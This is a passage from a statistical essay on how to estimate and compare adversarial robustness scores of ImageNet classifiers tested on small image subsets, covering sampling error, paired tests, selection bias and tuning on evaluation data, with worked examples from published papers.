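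An ordinary random sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of 2.9 points and would need about 1,200 images to match a balanced one. Balancing is worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but a score from 1,000 balanced images is still imprecise.

With only one image per class, the evaluator can't measure how much images of the same class differ, but can use the simple formula, which gives an interval that is slightly too wide. Qiu saw the same effect with mathematics problems. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, simple 95% intervals contained the correct value 99% of the time.

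A random subset of 500 images covers about 395 of the 1,000 classes on average, and a random subset of 1,000 images covers about 636. The missing classes don't bias the score, because they are missing at random. Drawing 500 classes at random and taking one image from each would reduce the margin in the example from 4.2 to 4.0 points. But if the evaluator always uses the first 500 classes, the score applies only to those classes.

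A score is much more uncertain when the images come from only a few classes than when they are sampled at random. Software often reads the validation set one class at a time, so the "first 1,000 images" may be all 50 images from each of 20 classes. In the usual order, these classes are all fish and birds. Even if the 20 classes were chosen at random, the margin in the example would be about 8.7 points, three times that of an ordinary random sample.

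Qiu measured a similar loss of precision for 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a language model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The simple intervals had almost the same width in both cases, so they did not reflect the loss of precision.

### Scores on correctly classified images only

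Some studies attack only the images that a model classifies correctly to begin with. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, drew 1,000 random validation images to compare 18 ImageNet models and excluded the ones that each model misclassified. The attack success rate then has a different denominator from robust accuracy. If A is clean accuracy and s is the share of correctly classified images that the attack breaks, then

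$$\text{robust accuracy}=A\,(1-s).$$

Croce and Hein tested the Engstrom ResNet-50 on 1,000 images. The model classified 634 correctly before the attack, and AutoAttack made it misclassify 358 of those. The attack success rate is therefore 358/634 = 56.5%, and the model withstood the attack on the other 43.5%. Multiplying that share by the clean accuracy gives the usual robust accuracy, 0.634 × 0.435 = 27.6%. Comparing the 43.5% with other models' robust accuracy would make this model look 16 points more robust than it is.

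The conditional score can also rank a worse model higher. MadryLab's ResNet-50s trained at 4/255 and 8/255 have clean accuracies of 62.42% and 47.91%, and they score 33.38% and 33.03% under PGD-100 at 4/255. If we count only the images each model classifies correctly before the attack, the scores become 53.5% and 68.9%. The second model then appears to be about 15 points more robust, although it classifies slightly fewer images correctly under attack and many fewer without one.

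A conditional score also needs its own margin, based on the number of images attacked. For 43.5% of 634 images, it is 3.9 points.

An evaluator can also measure clean accuracy on all 50,000 images and use that value in the conversion. MadryLab's figure of 62.42% for the Engstrom model gives 62.42% × 43.5% = 27.2%. The margin is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary score, because the sample's share of correctly classified images no longer affects the result.

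The conversion fails if the choice of images also depended on other models' results. Su and colleagues also ran a comparison on the 327 images that all 18 of their models classified correctly. These images are probably easier than the average image that any one of the models classifies correctly, so multiplying a model's score on them by its clean accuracy would probably overestimate its robust accuracy.

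Carlini and colleagues mention another definition, under which an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The resulting score can't be lower than robust accuracy, because it also counts an image as a success for the defence if the model gives it the same wrong label with and without the attack.

### Attack seeds and training runs

Error bars can describe several kinds of variation, so according to the author checklist reproduced in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers should state which kind theirs capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Miller suggests reporting the number of items tested and the standard error with every score.

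Changing an attack's random seed usually has little effect on an ordinary model's score. For the ResNet-18 that RobustBench attacked with four seeds, the standard error from the choice of 5,000 images is 0.61 points, about 60 times the standard deviation between the runs. An error bar based only on the four runs would make the score look far more precise than it is.

Defences with random outputs can vary much more between runs. Let q be the probability that the model classifies a particular attacked image correctly. For a score based on one run, Miller's division of the variance becomes

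$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{n}+\frac{\overline{q(1-q)}}{n}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the defence's randomness, so averaging repeated runs on the same images can reduce only the second. Croce and Hein classified the same attacked images five times with a randomised CIFAR-10 defence by Yang and colleagues. Its robust accuracy on 1,000 images averaged 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points across runs. The standard error of a single run is 1.39 points, and averaging more runs could not reduce it below about 1.1 points.

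Variation between training runs matters for conclusions about a training method. An interval for the Salman checkpoint describes only that set of weights. Repeating the training with a different random seed would produce different weights and probably a somewhat different score. Testing the original checkpoint on more images can't show how much the score would vary between runs.

The random seed has little effect on the clean accuracy of ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50s. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites an earlier study of 50 seeds in which the standard deviation was 0.1 points and the best and worst models were 0.5 points apart.

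Le and Cao's own experiments show that robustness can vary much more. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and then counted how many of 100 test images they could prove to have no adversarial example within a given budget. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but at one budget the share of images with a proof had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Testing each network on a different random set of 100 images would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points. Networks that scored higher on one half of the images also tended to score higher on the other half, so most of the variation came from the networks.

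This result probably overstates how much adversarially trained ResNet-50s would vary. Le and Cao used ordinary training and gave their software five minutes per image, so some of the variation may come from how easy the networks were to verify. Still, the result shows that networks with similar clean accuracy can differ in robustness. A claim that one training method is better than another therefore needs several training runs of each, which few groups have the resources to do on ImageNet.

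### Attack error is not in the interval

Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average-case robustness, such as accuracy under random noise, but not worst-case robustness. A larger sample doesn't reduce attack error.

In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu scored 71.40% under APGD-CE on the full test set of 10,000 images. The 95% interval for new images is 70.5% to 72.3%. Under the full AutoAttack, the same model scored 36.45% on the same images. The APGD-CE score was therefore at least 34.95 points too high, about 39 times the interval's margin of 0.9 points. Testing more images with APGD-CE would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

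The two ends of an interval therefore mean different things. Suppose a model scores 35% on 1,000 random images, with a Wilson interval of 32.1% to 38.0%. Since attack error can only raise the score, 38.0% is a reasonable upper limit for true robust accuracy, however weak the attack was. The lower end, 32.1%, is a limit only on the score this attack would produce on more images, and true robust accuracy could be well below it.

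## How much do scores change from one subset to another?

Four evaluations of the Engstrom ResNet-50 used AutoAttack at 4/255, each on a different set of images. The robust accuracies range from 27.6% to 31.06%:

| Evaluation | Images | Clean accuracy on those images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 1,000 | 63.4% | 27.6% |
| RobustBench | 5,000 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| Liu and colleagues (ARES-Bench) | 1,000 | 63.4% | 30.9% |
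| Nie and colleagues | 512 | not listed | 31.06% |

The spread of almost 3.5 points is larger than the 3.0-point gap between this model and the Wong ResNet-50 on RobustBench's images. Someone who compared this model's score from one row with another model's score from a different evaluation could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

The spread among the four scores is about what chance would produce. With 1,000 random images, a score near 29% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.0. The two 1,000-image scores are 3.3 points apart, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A chi-squared test compares all four scores at once by squaring each score's distance from the pooled average, dividing by the variance expected from the number of images, and adding up the results.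 The total is 3.4, and random sampling alone would give 3 on average.

The clean accuracies give no warning of the gap. In both sets of 1,000 images, the model classified exactly 634 correctly before the attack, but it withstood AutoAttack on 276 images in one set and 309 in the other. Let c be a model's clean accuracy and r its robust accuracy. Every image that survives the attack is also correct without it, so the covariance between the two outcomes for one image is r − rc. Dividing by the standard deviations gives their correlation, which is also the correlation between the two scores across random subsets:

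$$\rho=\frac{r(1-c)}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\,c(1-c)}}=\sqrt{\frac{r(1-c)}{c(1-r)}}.$$

For the Engstrom model, r is about 0.29 and c about 0.63, so the correlation is about 0.5. Clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 25% (0.5²) of the variation in robust accuracy, so a subset with average clean accuracy can still be unusually easy or hard under attack.

### DiffPure's 512-image check

Nie and colleagues tested their purification defence, DiffPure, on 512 random images because each attack step needed 50 to 150 evaluations of the diffusion model. To find out whether so few images were enough, they ran AutoAttack on existing robust models and compared the results with RobustBench's. These are the ImageNet results at 4/255:

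| Model | RobustBench | 512 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 29.22% | 31.06% | +1.84 points |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 26.24% | 26.95% | +0.71 points |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 34.96% | 37.89% | +2.93 points |
| WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | 38.14% | 39.25% | +1.11 points |

They reported that most baselines' scores differed by less than 1.5 points between the subset and the full set, and that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. They concluded that the subset was an efficient and effective basis for evaluation. Across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 16 of their 25 baselines were within 1.5 points, but only two of the four ImageNet models were. Those four models kept the same order on the subset. But on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit, a model by Rony and colleagues led one by Ding and colleagues by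 0.35 points on the full test set and trailed it by 1.36 on the subset.

Agreement to within 1.5 points is weaker evidence than it sounds. At a robust accuracy of 35%, a score from 512 random images has a standard error of 2.1 points. It will be within 1.5 points of the full-set score about half the time, so this check would often succeed even though the 95% margin is more than four points. The ImageNet reference scores also have some sampling error because they come from 5,000 images, although Nie and colleagues describe RobustBench's scores as results for the whole test set.

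The baseline scores are also not independent, because all four ImageNet models were evaluated on the same 512 images. All four scored higher than on RobustBench, by 1.6 points on average. If a subset happens to contain many easy images, every similar model scores higher on it, so adding a fifth or sixth baseline would mostly measure the same sampling error again.

The check still estimates how easy this subset is for adversarially trained models. It is unknown whether DiffPure gained as much from the easy images, because it puts a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier and so may fail on different images than an adversarially trained network does.

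Nie and colleagues handled the main ResNet-50 comparison well, testing DiffPure and the Salman model on the same subset, where DiffPure led by three points. Using the Salman model's RobustBench score instead would have nearly doubled the lead to 6.0 points. They were less careful with DeiT-S, a small Transformer. In the introduction, they claim an improvement of up to 7.68 points on ImageNet. This is DiffPure's 43.18% minus a baseline score of 35.50%, which they copied from the baseline's own paper. The two scores probably come from different images, so part of the improvement may be due to an easy subset.

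The check also can't reveal attack error, because it compares two AutoAttack scores for each baseline, and AutoAttack works about equally well on both sets of images. It doesn't test whether AutoAttack could find DiffPure's adversarial examples using approximate gradients. Later attacks with exact gradients reduced the ResNet-50 version's robust accuracy to 22% on 100 images. Even a perfectly representative subset would not have prevented the original overestimate.

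### Ten models on two sets of images

A larger comparison is possible because ten robust ImageNet models have AutoAttack scores both on the 1,000 ARES-Bench images and in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The scores on the ARES-Bench images come from Liu and colleagues and from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, which reused the same images. All ten models score higher on the ARES-Bench images, by 3.4 points on average:

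| Model | ARES-Bench images | Xie and colleagues | Difference under AutoAttack | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ARES model | 62.3% | 57.26% | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-B, Singh and colleagues | 58.5% | 53.84% | 4.7 points | 1.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues | 60.5% | 55.86% | 4.6 points | 1.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-S, Singh and colleagues | 53.6% | 49.65% | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
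| ConvNeXt-L, ARES model | 60.1% | 56.42% | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | 56.0% | 52.66% | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Swin-B, ARES model | 57.3% | 54.30% | 3.0 points | 0.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-B, ARES model | 56.8% | 54.04% | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |
| ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues | 50.1% | 47.60% | 2.5 points | 1.0 points |
| WideResNet-101-2, Peng and colleagues | 49.6% | 48.96% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

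Xie and colleagues report scores such as 58.31% and 49.65%, which rule out a test on 5,000 images. With 5,000 images, each image changes the score by 0.02 points, so every score would end in an even digit. The same scores rule out 1,000 images, but they are consistent with 10,000 or all 50,000.

All ten models were tested on the same 1,000 images, so an unusually easy or hard sample would tend to shift all their scores in the same direction. Ten differences in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence against chance than ten independent differences would be. Chance affects the average score most if all ten models succeed and fail on exactly the same images. The average then varies as much as a single model's score, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. An offset of 3.4 points is slightly more than two standard errors, which chance would produce about 3% or 4% of the time. Real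 models disagree on some images, so the true probability is somewhat lower.

Other results suggest that luck accounts for about half of the offset. The images in the ARES-Bench sample seem to be easier than average. Liu and colleagues list clean accuracy on both the sample and the full validation set for 19 adversarially trained models. Accuracy is higher on the sample for 17 of them, and the average difference across all 19 is 0.8 points. Under AutoAttack, the Engstrom and Salman ResNet-50s score 1.7 and 1.9 points higher on the sample than on RobustBench's 5,000 images.

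The ConvNeXt-B in the table appears to have a third score, 56.1%, which Singh and colleagues measured on RobustBench's images. This is about 2.4 points below its score on the ARES-Bench images and 2.3 points above Xie and colleagues' score. The 2.4-point difference is similar to the differences for the ResNet-50s and could easily be due to chance. The 2.3-point difference is less likely to be, because Singh and colleagues and Xie and colleagues each used at least 5,000 images. Even if Xie and colleagues used only 10,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points.

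The clean accuracies also point to a difference in procedure. For the four ARES models in the table, Xie and colleagues' clean accuracies are 0.5 to 0.7 points lower than those Liu and colleagues measured on the full validation set. If Xie and colleagues used all 50,000 images, sampling error can't explain the difference. The same weights and images should give the same answers unless the two groups prepared the images differently or used different software. For example, one program may shrink a photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and then crop the central 224 by 224 square, while another uses a different size or interpolation method. If Xie and colleagues used 10,000 random images, a shortfall of 0.6 points would not be surprising.

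A fault in the ARES-Bench evaluation is a less likely explanation, because Reznik and colleagues confirmed its results for the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L after loading both models through RobustBench. A difference in how the groups ran AutoAttack is also less likely, because the PGD-100 scores of the ten models differ by almost as much, 3.3 points on average.

The offset is large enough to change how models rank. A new model that scored 60% on the ARES-Bench images would beat every AutoAttack score that Xie and colleagues list, even though the Swin-L, the Singh ConvNeXt-L and the ARES ConvNeXt-L all score higher on those images. Subtracting 3.4 points from the new score would not fix this, because the offset ranges from 0.6 to 5.0 points. The comparison requires running the older models on the new model's images, with the same preprocessing.

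### How selection biases a score

The calculations so far assume that every image was equally likely to be chosen. If the selection favours some images, the score has a bias that the standard error doesn't measure.

The most common mistake is to take the first N images from a folder sorted by class. The previous section showed how uncertain the score is when the first 1,000 images are all fish and birds. The first 5,000 images still cover only 100 of the 1,000 classes, and in the usual order these are all animals, so the score depends only on how well the model recognises animals. Shuffling the file list with a fixed random seed before taking the first N avoids this, and publishing the chosen file names lets others use the same images.

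Filtering images by whether models classify them correctly has a stronger effect. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images has three groups:

| Group | Images | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model in the study classifies them correctly | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| This model and others classify only some correctly | 300 | 150 | 15 |
| No model classifies them correctly | 200 | 0 | 0 |

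The model's robust accuracy is 315/1,000, or 31.5%. Under the same attack, the same model scores 315/650, or 48.5%, on the images it classified correctly before the attack, and 300/500, or 60%, on the images that every model did. The last score also depends on which other models are in the study. Adding a weak one leaves fewer images that all models classify correctly, and those tend to be easier, so the other models' scores usually rise.

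A filter can also make a subset especially hard for the kind of model used to select its images. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its creators chose because they are hard for a ResNet-50. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of them correctly, compared with 2.2% for VGG13, an older network, even though the ResNet-50 is more accurate on the validation set (75.9% against 69.6%). Another ResNet-50, which learned its image features without labels, scored 4.0% on ImageNet-A, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the low score. A subset chosen with the help of one defence could similarly favour or penalise that defence.

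Even scores on random subsets are biased if the evaluator chooses which one to report after seeing them. Suppose someone tests a model with a robust accuracy of 35% on five random subsets of 500 images and reports the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the reported score would be about 2.5 points too high. Developers can unintentionally cause a similar bias by choosing the best of several training runs on the same images that they use for the final score. Choosing the run on one subset and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

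### The million-image test

The largest change in the literature comes from a test on CC1M, a collection of a million images. Xie and colleagues built it from Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned pictures from the web. They removed placeholders for missing pictures and images without real content, such as icons. They then scored the remaining images by how unusual they were in the internal representation of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, and kept the million closest to the median.

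These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues replaced the correct label with the model's own prediction on the unmodified picture. The resulting score, which they call relative robustness, is

$$\text{relative robustness}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta_i)_c=\arg\max_c f(x_i)_c\big\},$$

where δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack found for picture i. Like the prediction-change score that Carlini and colleagues mention, relative robustness gives a model credit for keeping a wrong prediction, so it can't be lower than robust accuracy on the same images.

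Xie and colleagues attacked the five highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench with their 100-step probability margin attack. Relative robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on CC1M, and the order of the models changed. They describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, which suggests that small tests miss weaknesses that appear with more images.

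Testing on more images does not by itself tend to lower a model's average score, because a random subset of any size has the same expected score as the full collection. If a model keeps its prediction on 18% of a million pictures, it should keep it on about 18% of a random 10,000 of them, give or take 0.8 points. A larger test makes the estimate more precise.

Xie and colleagues' supplementary results confirm this. AutoAttack was too slow for the full collection, so they ran it on 10,000 random CC1M images, and relative robustness was between 16.3% and 17.6%. In the same table, it was between 16.5% and 18.0% under their own attack. The low scores therefore appear even with a tiny fraction of the million images. That fraction may be smaller than reported, because all but one of the table's 45 scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they used 5,000 images.

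The small sample also reproduced a more detailed result, the gap between two attacks. On the full collection, Xie and colleagues' attack gave scores 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 3.34 to 12.06 points lower on the small sample (supplementary table).

The kind of image explains differences in score much better than the number of images does. Liu and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 without an attack on three collections of 50,000 images each, and its accuracy varied by 57 points. It scored 66.1% on the ImageNet validation set, 21.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches, and 9.1% on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

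Web pictures are probably easy to attack because many don't clearly show any of the 1,000 ImageNet objects. The model must still assign a label, and the top label may score only slightly higher than the second. In the linear approximation behind the FAB attack, the distance to the decision boundary is this lead divided by the sum of the absolute gradient differences. If that sum is 100, a lead of 3 puts the boundary 0.03 away, or almost eight colour levels. A lead of 0.1 puts it a quarter of a level away, well within the budget of four levels. Xie and colleagues did not report the models' confidence, but comparing ImageNet and CC1M pictures with similar leads would be a simple test of this explanation.

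The CC1M result is still a useful warning that predictions which are stable on ImageNet photographs can be very unstable on other pictures. It is harder to say how many of the changed predictions are failures, because if a picture of a wedding contains none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, neither the original prediction nor the new one is correct. Measuring robust accuracy on web pictures would require labelling at least a sample of them. A thousand labelled pictures would give a margin of error of about three points at most, which is small compared with the 40-point drop that Xie and colleagues found.

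## Can a small subset show that one defence beats another?

A subset of 1,000 images can show that one defence beats another by two or three points, provided both are tested on the same images and usually succeed or fail on the same ones. This is possible even though each score has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, because much of that margin covers the chance that the subset is unusually easy or hard, which would shift both scores in the same direction.

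Suppose defences A and B face the same 1,000 images under attack:

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 290 | 60 | 350 |
| A wrong | 40 | 610 | 650 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Defence A scores 35% and defence B scores 33% on the same 1,000 images. They have the same outcome on 900 of them, so the comparison depends only on the other 100. A is correct on 60 of those and B on 40, which accounts for A's 20-image lead.

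Give each image a value of +1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the difference in robust accuracy. If b images favour A and c favour B, the average squared value is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac1n\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\Big(\frac{b-c}{n}\Big)^2\right]}.$$

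In the example, the standard error is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.0 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points. An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent would add their variances and get a standard error of 2.1 points. The interval would then run from −2.2 to 6.2 points. Because that range includes zero, the evaluator could not conclude from the same data that A is ahead.

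The two calculations differ because only the paired one accounts for the covariance, which measures how much the models tend to succeed on the same images. Miller shows that the paired variance is the sum of the separate variances minus twice the covariance, or 0.2275 + 0.2211 − 2 × 0.1745 = 0.0996 in this example. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores, which is 0.78 here.

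### McNemar's test

If A and B were equally robust, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks how surprising the observed split would then be:

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{60-40}{\sqrt{100}}=2.0.$$

If the two models were equally robust, the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would be 4.6%, just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. If one of A's 60 images had counted for B instead, the p-value would be 7.2%.

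In such a close case, the version of the test also matters. The exact binomial test and the standard test with a continuity correction both give a p-value of 5.7%. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 4.6%.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares these versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it was needlessly strict. The mid-p test's rate stayed below 5%, and the standard test's reached at most 5.4%. The paper advises against the exact and continuity-corrected versions. An evaluator should still choose the version before seeing the result, and even then a conclusion that depends on the choice is weak.

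### How many images does a small gain need?

Let d be the share of images on which the defences disagree and Δ the true gain. For a small gain, the standard error is close to √(d/n). To have an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power, the gain must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\Delta^2}=\frac{7.84\,d}{\Delta^2}.$$

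| Images with different outcomes | To detect a 2-point gain | To detect a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 15,700 |

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses a formula by Miettinen and colleagues for paired medical tests. For 10% disagreement, this formula gives nearly the same answers, 1,944 and 7,831 images. Without pairing, detecting a gain from 33% to 35% would take about 8,800 images for each defence.

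If two defences disagree on 10% of images, a test on 1,000 images has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain, and a test on 500 images has about a 30% chance. On 500 images, the measured gain must reach 2.8 points to be significant. A true 2-point gain reaches that threshold only when sampling error inflates it, so the published figure will tend to be too high.

The two models may disagree on more than 10% of images. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about as large as the variance of one model's score. At 35% accuracy, that would mean the models disagree on about 23% of images, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4,500 images. But language models' answers vary from run to run, so two deterministic image classifiers may well agree more often.

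Even two runs of the same randomised defence give different outcomes on some images. The score of Yang and colleagues' defence on 1,000 images had a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points between runs, which implies that two runs differ on about 2 × 1,000 × 0.0085² ≈ 14% of the images.

Averaging several runs per image reduces this noise. Wang estimates that, on a programming test with 164 problems, pairing alone lowers the smallest significant difference between typical language models from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

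### The gains that recent papers report

A reader who has only the two defences' scores on the same images can still work out how many images they could disagree on if the lead is to be significant. A lead of k images is significant only if k/√(b + c) is at least 1.96, where b + c is the number of images on which the defences disagree, so that number can be at most k²/3.84.

Huang and colleagues tested MANI-Pure and other defences on 1,000 ImageNet images. The defence closest to MANI-Pure in performance was OSCP, a fast purifier, under AutoAttack, and DDPM++ under PGD. *NADD* reports 44.23% on 512 images, against 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier.

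| Comparison on ImageNet | Lead in points | Lead in images | Most disagreements for a significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANI-Pure over OSCP, AutoAttack | 0.6 | 6 | 8 |
| MANI-Pure over DDPM++, PGD | 1.3 | 13 | 43 |
| NADD over Lee and Kim | 2.1 | about 11 | 31 |

The AutoAttack lead would be significant only if MANI-Pure and OSCP disagreed on no more than 8 images in 1,000, which is implausible for defences that add random noise. MANI-Pure could still be slightly better, since it has the highest robust accuracy in all five of the paper's ImageNet tests, but those tests share the same images, so their results are not independent. The paper also reports a 3.8-point lead over all rivals under BPDA, although in its table OSCP is only 1.3 points behind.

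Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report 75.6% under PGD-100 for a purifier with a ResNet-50, against 73.89% for OSCP. They don't state the number of test images. They claim average gains of 1.14, 0.64 and 0.04 points under PGD-100, AutoAttack and a 200-step PGD at 8/255. Each figure averages the gains in clean and robust accuracy, and all three match a comparison with OSCP's scores under PGD-100 at 4/255. For the 200-step PGD, the robust gain is 0.31 points. If the two defences disagreed on 10% of images, detecting a gain of that size would take about 82,000 images, more than the validation set contains.

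### Scores from different subsets

Wang compares an unpaired test to two students who sat different years' exams: the one with the higher mark may simply have had the easier paper. The standard error of the difference then has to include both samples in full:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

Suppose a new defence scores about 35% on 1,000 random images. The margin of error for the difference between this score and a similar published one is 4.2 points if the published score comes from another 1,000 images. The margin is still 3.2 points if the published score comes from RobustBench's 5,000 images, because the small new sample contributes most of the error. Both margins assume identical preprocessing. When two groups separately tested the same ten models, their scores differed by 3.4 points on average.

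A laboratory that always uses the same subset can't reduce this error by averaging its results. If its 500 images happen to be 3 points too easy, every defence it develops will score about 3 points too high against published rivals. Only comparisons between models tested on that subset remain fair.

*NADD* takes the scores of competing defences from their papers, and cites earlier work to support the view that results on a subset differ little from those on the whole test set. If its score and Lee and Kim's are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is up to 3.1 points, so the 95% interval for the 2.1-point lead could run from about −4 to 8 points.

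The attacks seem to differ too. *NADD* presents the comparison as using AutoAttack, but the scores it lists for DiffPure and the Salman ResNet-50 are the ones Lee and Kim obtained with 20-step PGD. *DBLP* also labels Lee and Kim's own 42.15% as a PGD result.

### Picking the best of many variants

Developers usually test several versions of a defence, with different noise levels, losses and training settings, then report the best. This inflates the score even if all the versions are equally robust, just as reporting the best of several random subsets would.

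Suppose ten defences all have a true robust accuracy of 35%, and each is tested on a separate sample of 500 images. The standard error of each score is then 2.13 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, above the true value.

Testing all the variants on the same 500 images reduces the effect, because an easy subset helps every variant and the choice depends only on the images where their results differ. If each pair of variants differs on 10% of images, the part of the error specific to one variant has a standard deviation of √(0.10/(2 × 500)), or 1.0 percentage points.

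| Equally good variants | Excess of the best, separate samples | Excess of the best, same images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |

An excess of 1.5 points is as large as most of the gains in the papers above. Selection also makes false positives more likely in McNemar's test. If ten variants and a baseline are all equally robust and equally similar to one another, the chance that at least one variant significantly beats the baseline is about 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

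Holm's procedure corrects the test for this. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With ten comparisons, the best variant needs a p-value below 0.5%, so the 60–40 split would not be significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every pair of models tested, including pairs the user might not have reported. The correction is valid only if every variant tested is counted, and it does not correct the winner's inflated score.

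### Tuning on the evaluation subset

Tuning on the same subset adds to the problem. A developer who keeps every change that gets two or three more images right under attack will gradually fit the defence to those images. Counting the variants in the final paper then understates how many choices chance could have influenced.

In the DBLP paper, two numerical solvers for the denoising step score 75.40% and 75.60%, a difference of one image in 500 or two in 1,000. Three ways of using edge maps score 74.2%, 74.8% and 75.6%, and three training losses score 65.1%, 73.5% and 75.6%. The best score in each comparison equals the headline result, which suggests that the same images were used to compare the options and to report that result. The 10-point gain from using a training loss at all is far too large to come from picking the best score, but the 0.2-point gain from the solver could easily be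 chance.

A held-out subset removes this bias. The developer draws two separate random subsets in advance, tunes on one, fixes every setting, and then runs the chosen defence and the baselines once on the other. In the example with ten equally good variants tested on separate samples, the winner would score about 38.3% on its tuning images and, on average, 35% on the held-out ones. If the developer resumes tuning after seeing the result, the held-out subset becomes another tuning subset, and the developer needs new images for the final score. The validation set has 50,000 images, which is enough to draw new subsets.

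### When the attack is weaker against one defence

Pairing and a held-out subset don't help if the attack misses more adversarial examples on one defence than on the other. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model, so running the same attack on both defences doesn't make the comparison fair.

In the example, suppose a stronger attack would break A on 25 of the 60 images that only A withstood, and change nothing else. The split would then be 35 to 40, with B ahead. Yet running the weak attack on 10,000 images would, at the original rates, give a split of 600 to 400 and z = 6.3, which almost anyone would accept as proof that A is better.

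The choice of attack especially affects comparisons involving purifiers. On CIFAR-10, *NADD* lists its WideResNet-28-10 version 3.7 points ahead of Lee and Kim's purifier under PGD, but only 0.6 points ahead under AutoAttack. NADD's own score differs by 11.6 points between the two attacks. The DBLP paper doesn't specify whether PGD-100 used gradients through the purifier or only through the ResNet-50 classifier behind it. If it used only the classifier's gradients, the attack would be far weaker against DBLP than against an adversarially trained model.

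Tuning can make the imbalance worse. In *NADD*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, injecting more noise during denoising raised robust accuracy under L-infinity PGD. The extra noise may have improved the defence, or it may have made the gradients harder for the attack to follow. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring setting will favour both effects, and the attack will be just as weak on held-out images.

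## How should limited computing time be spent?

Evaluators use subsets because strong attacks are slow. On one consumer graphics card, Xie and colleagues attacked a robust Swin-B in 766 seconds with PGD-100 and 718 seconds with their probability margin attack (PMA). AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds (about six hours), 31 times as long as PMA.

They don't state how many images they timed. The only AutoAttack sample they describe for these web pictures has 10,000 images. If they timed that sample, each image took 2.2 seconds, and their full collection of a million would take about 26 days. They expected the full run to take several months, so they probably timed fewer than 10,000. The ratio between the attacks' times still holds if all of them ran on the same images, but the times can't be used to predict how long another test will take.

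### What one image costs

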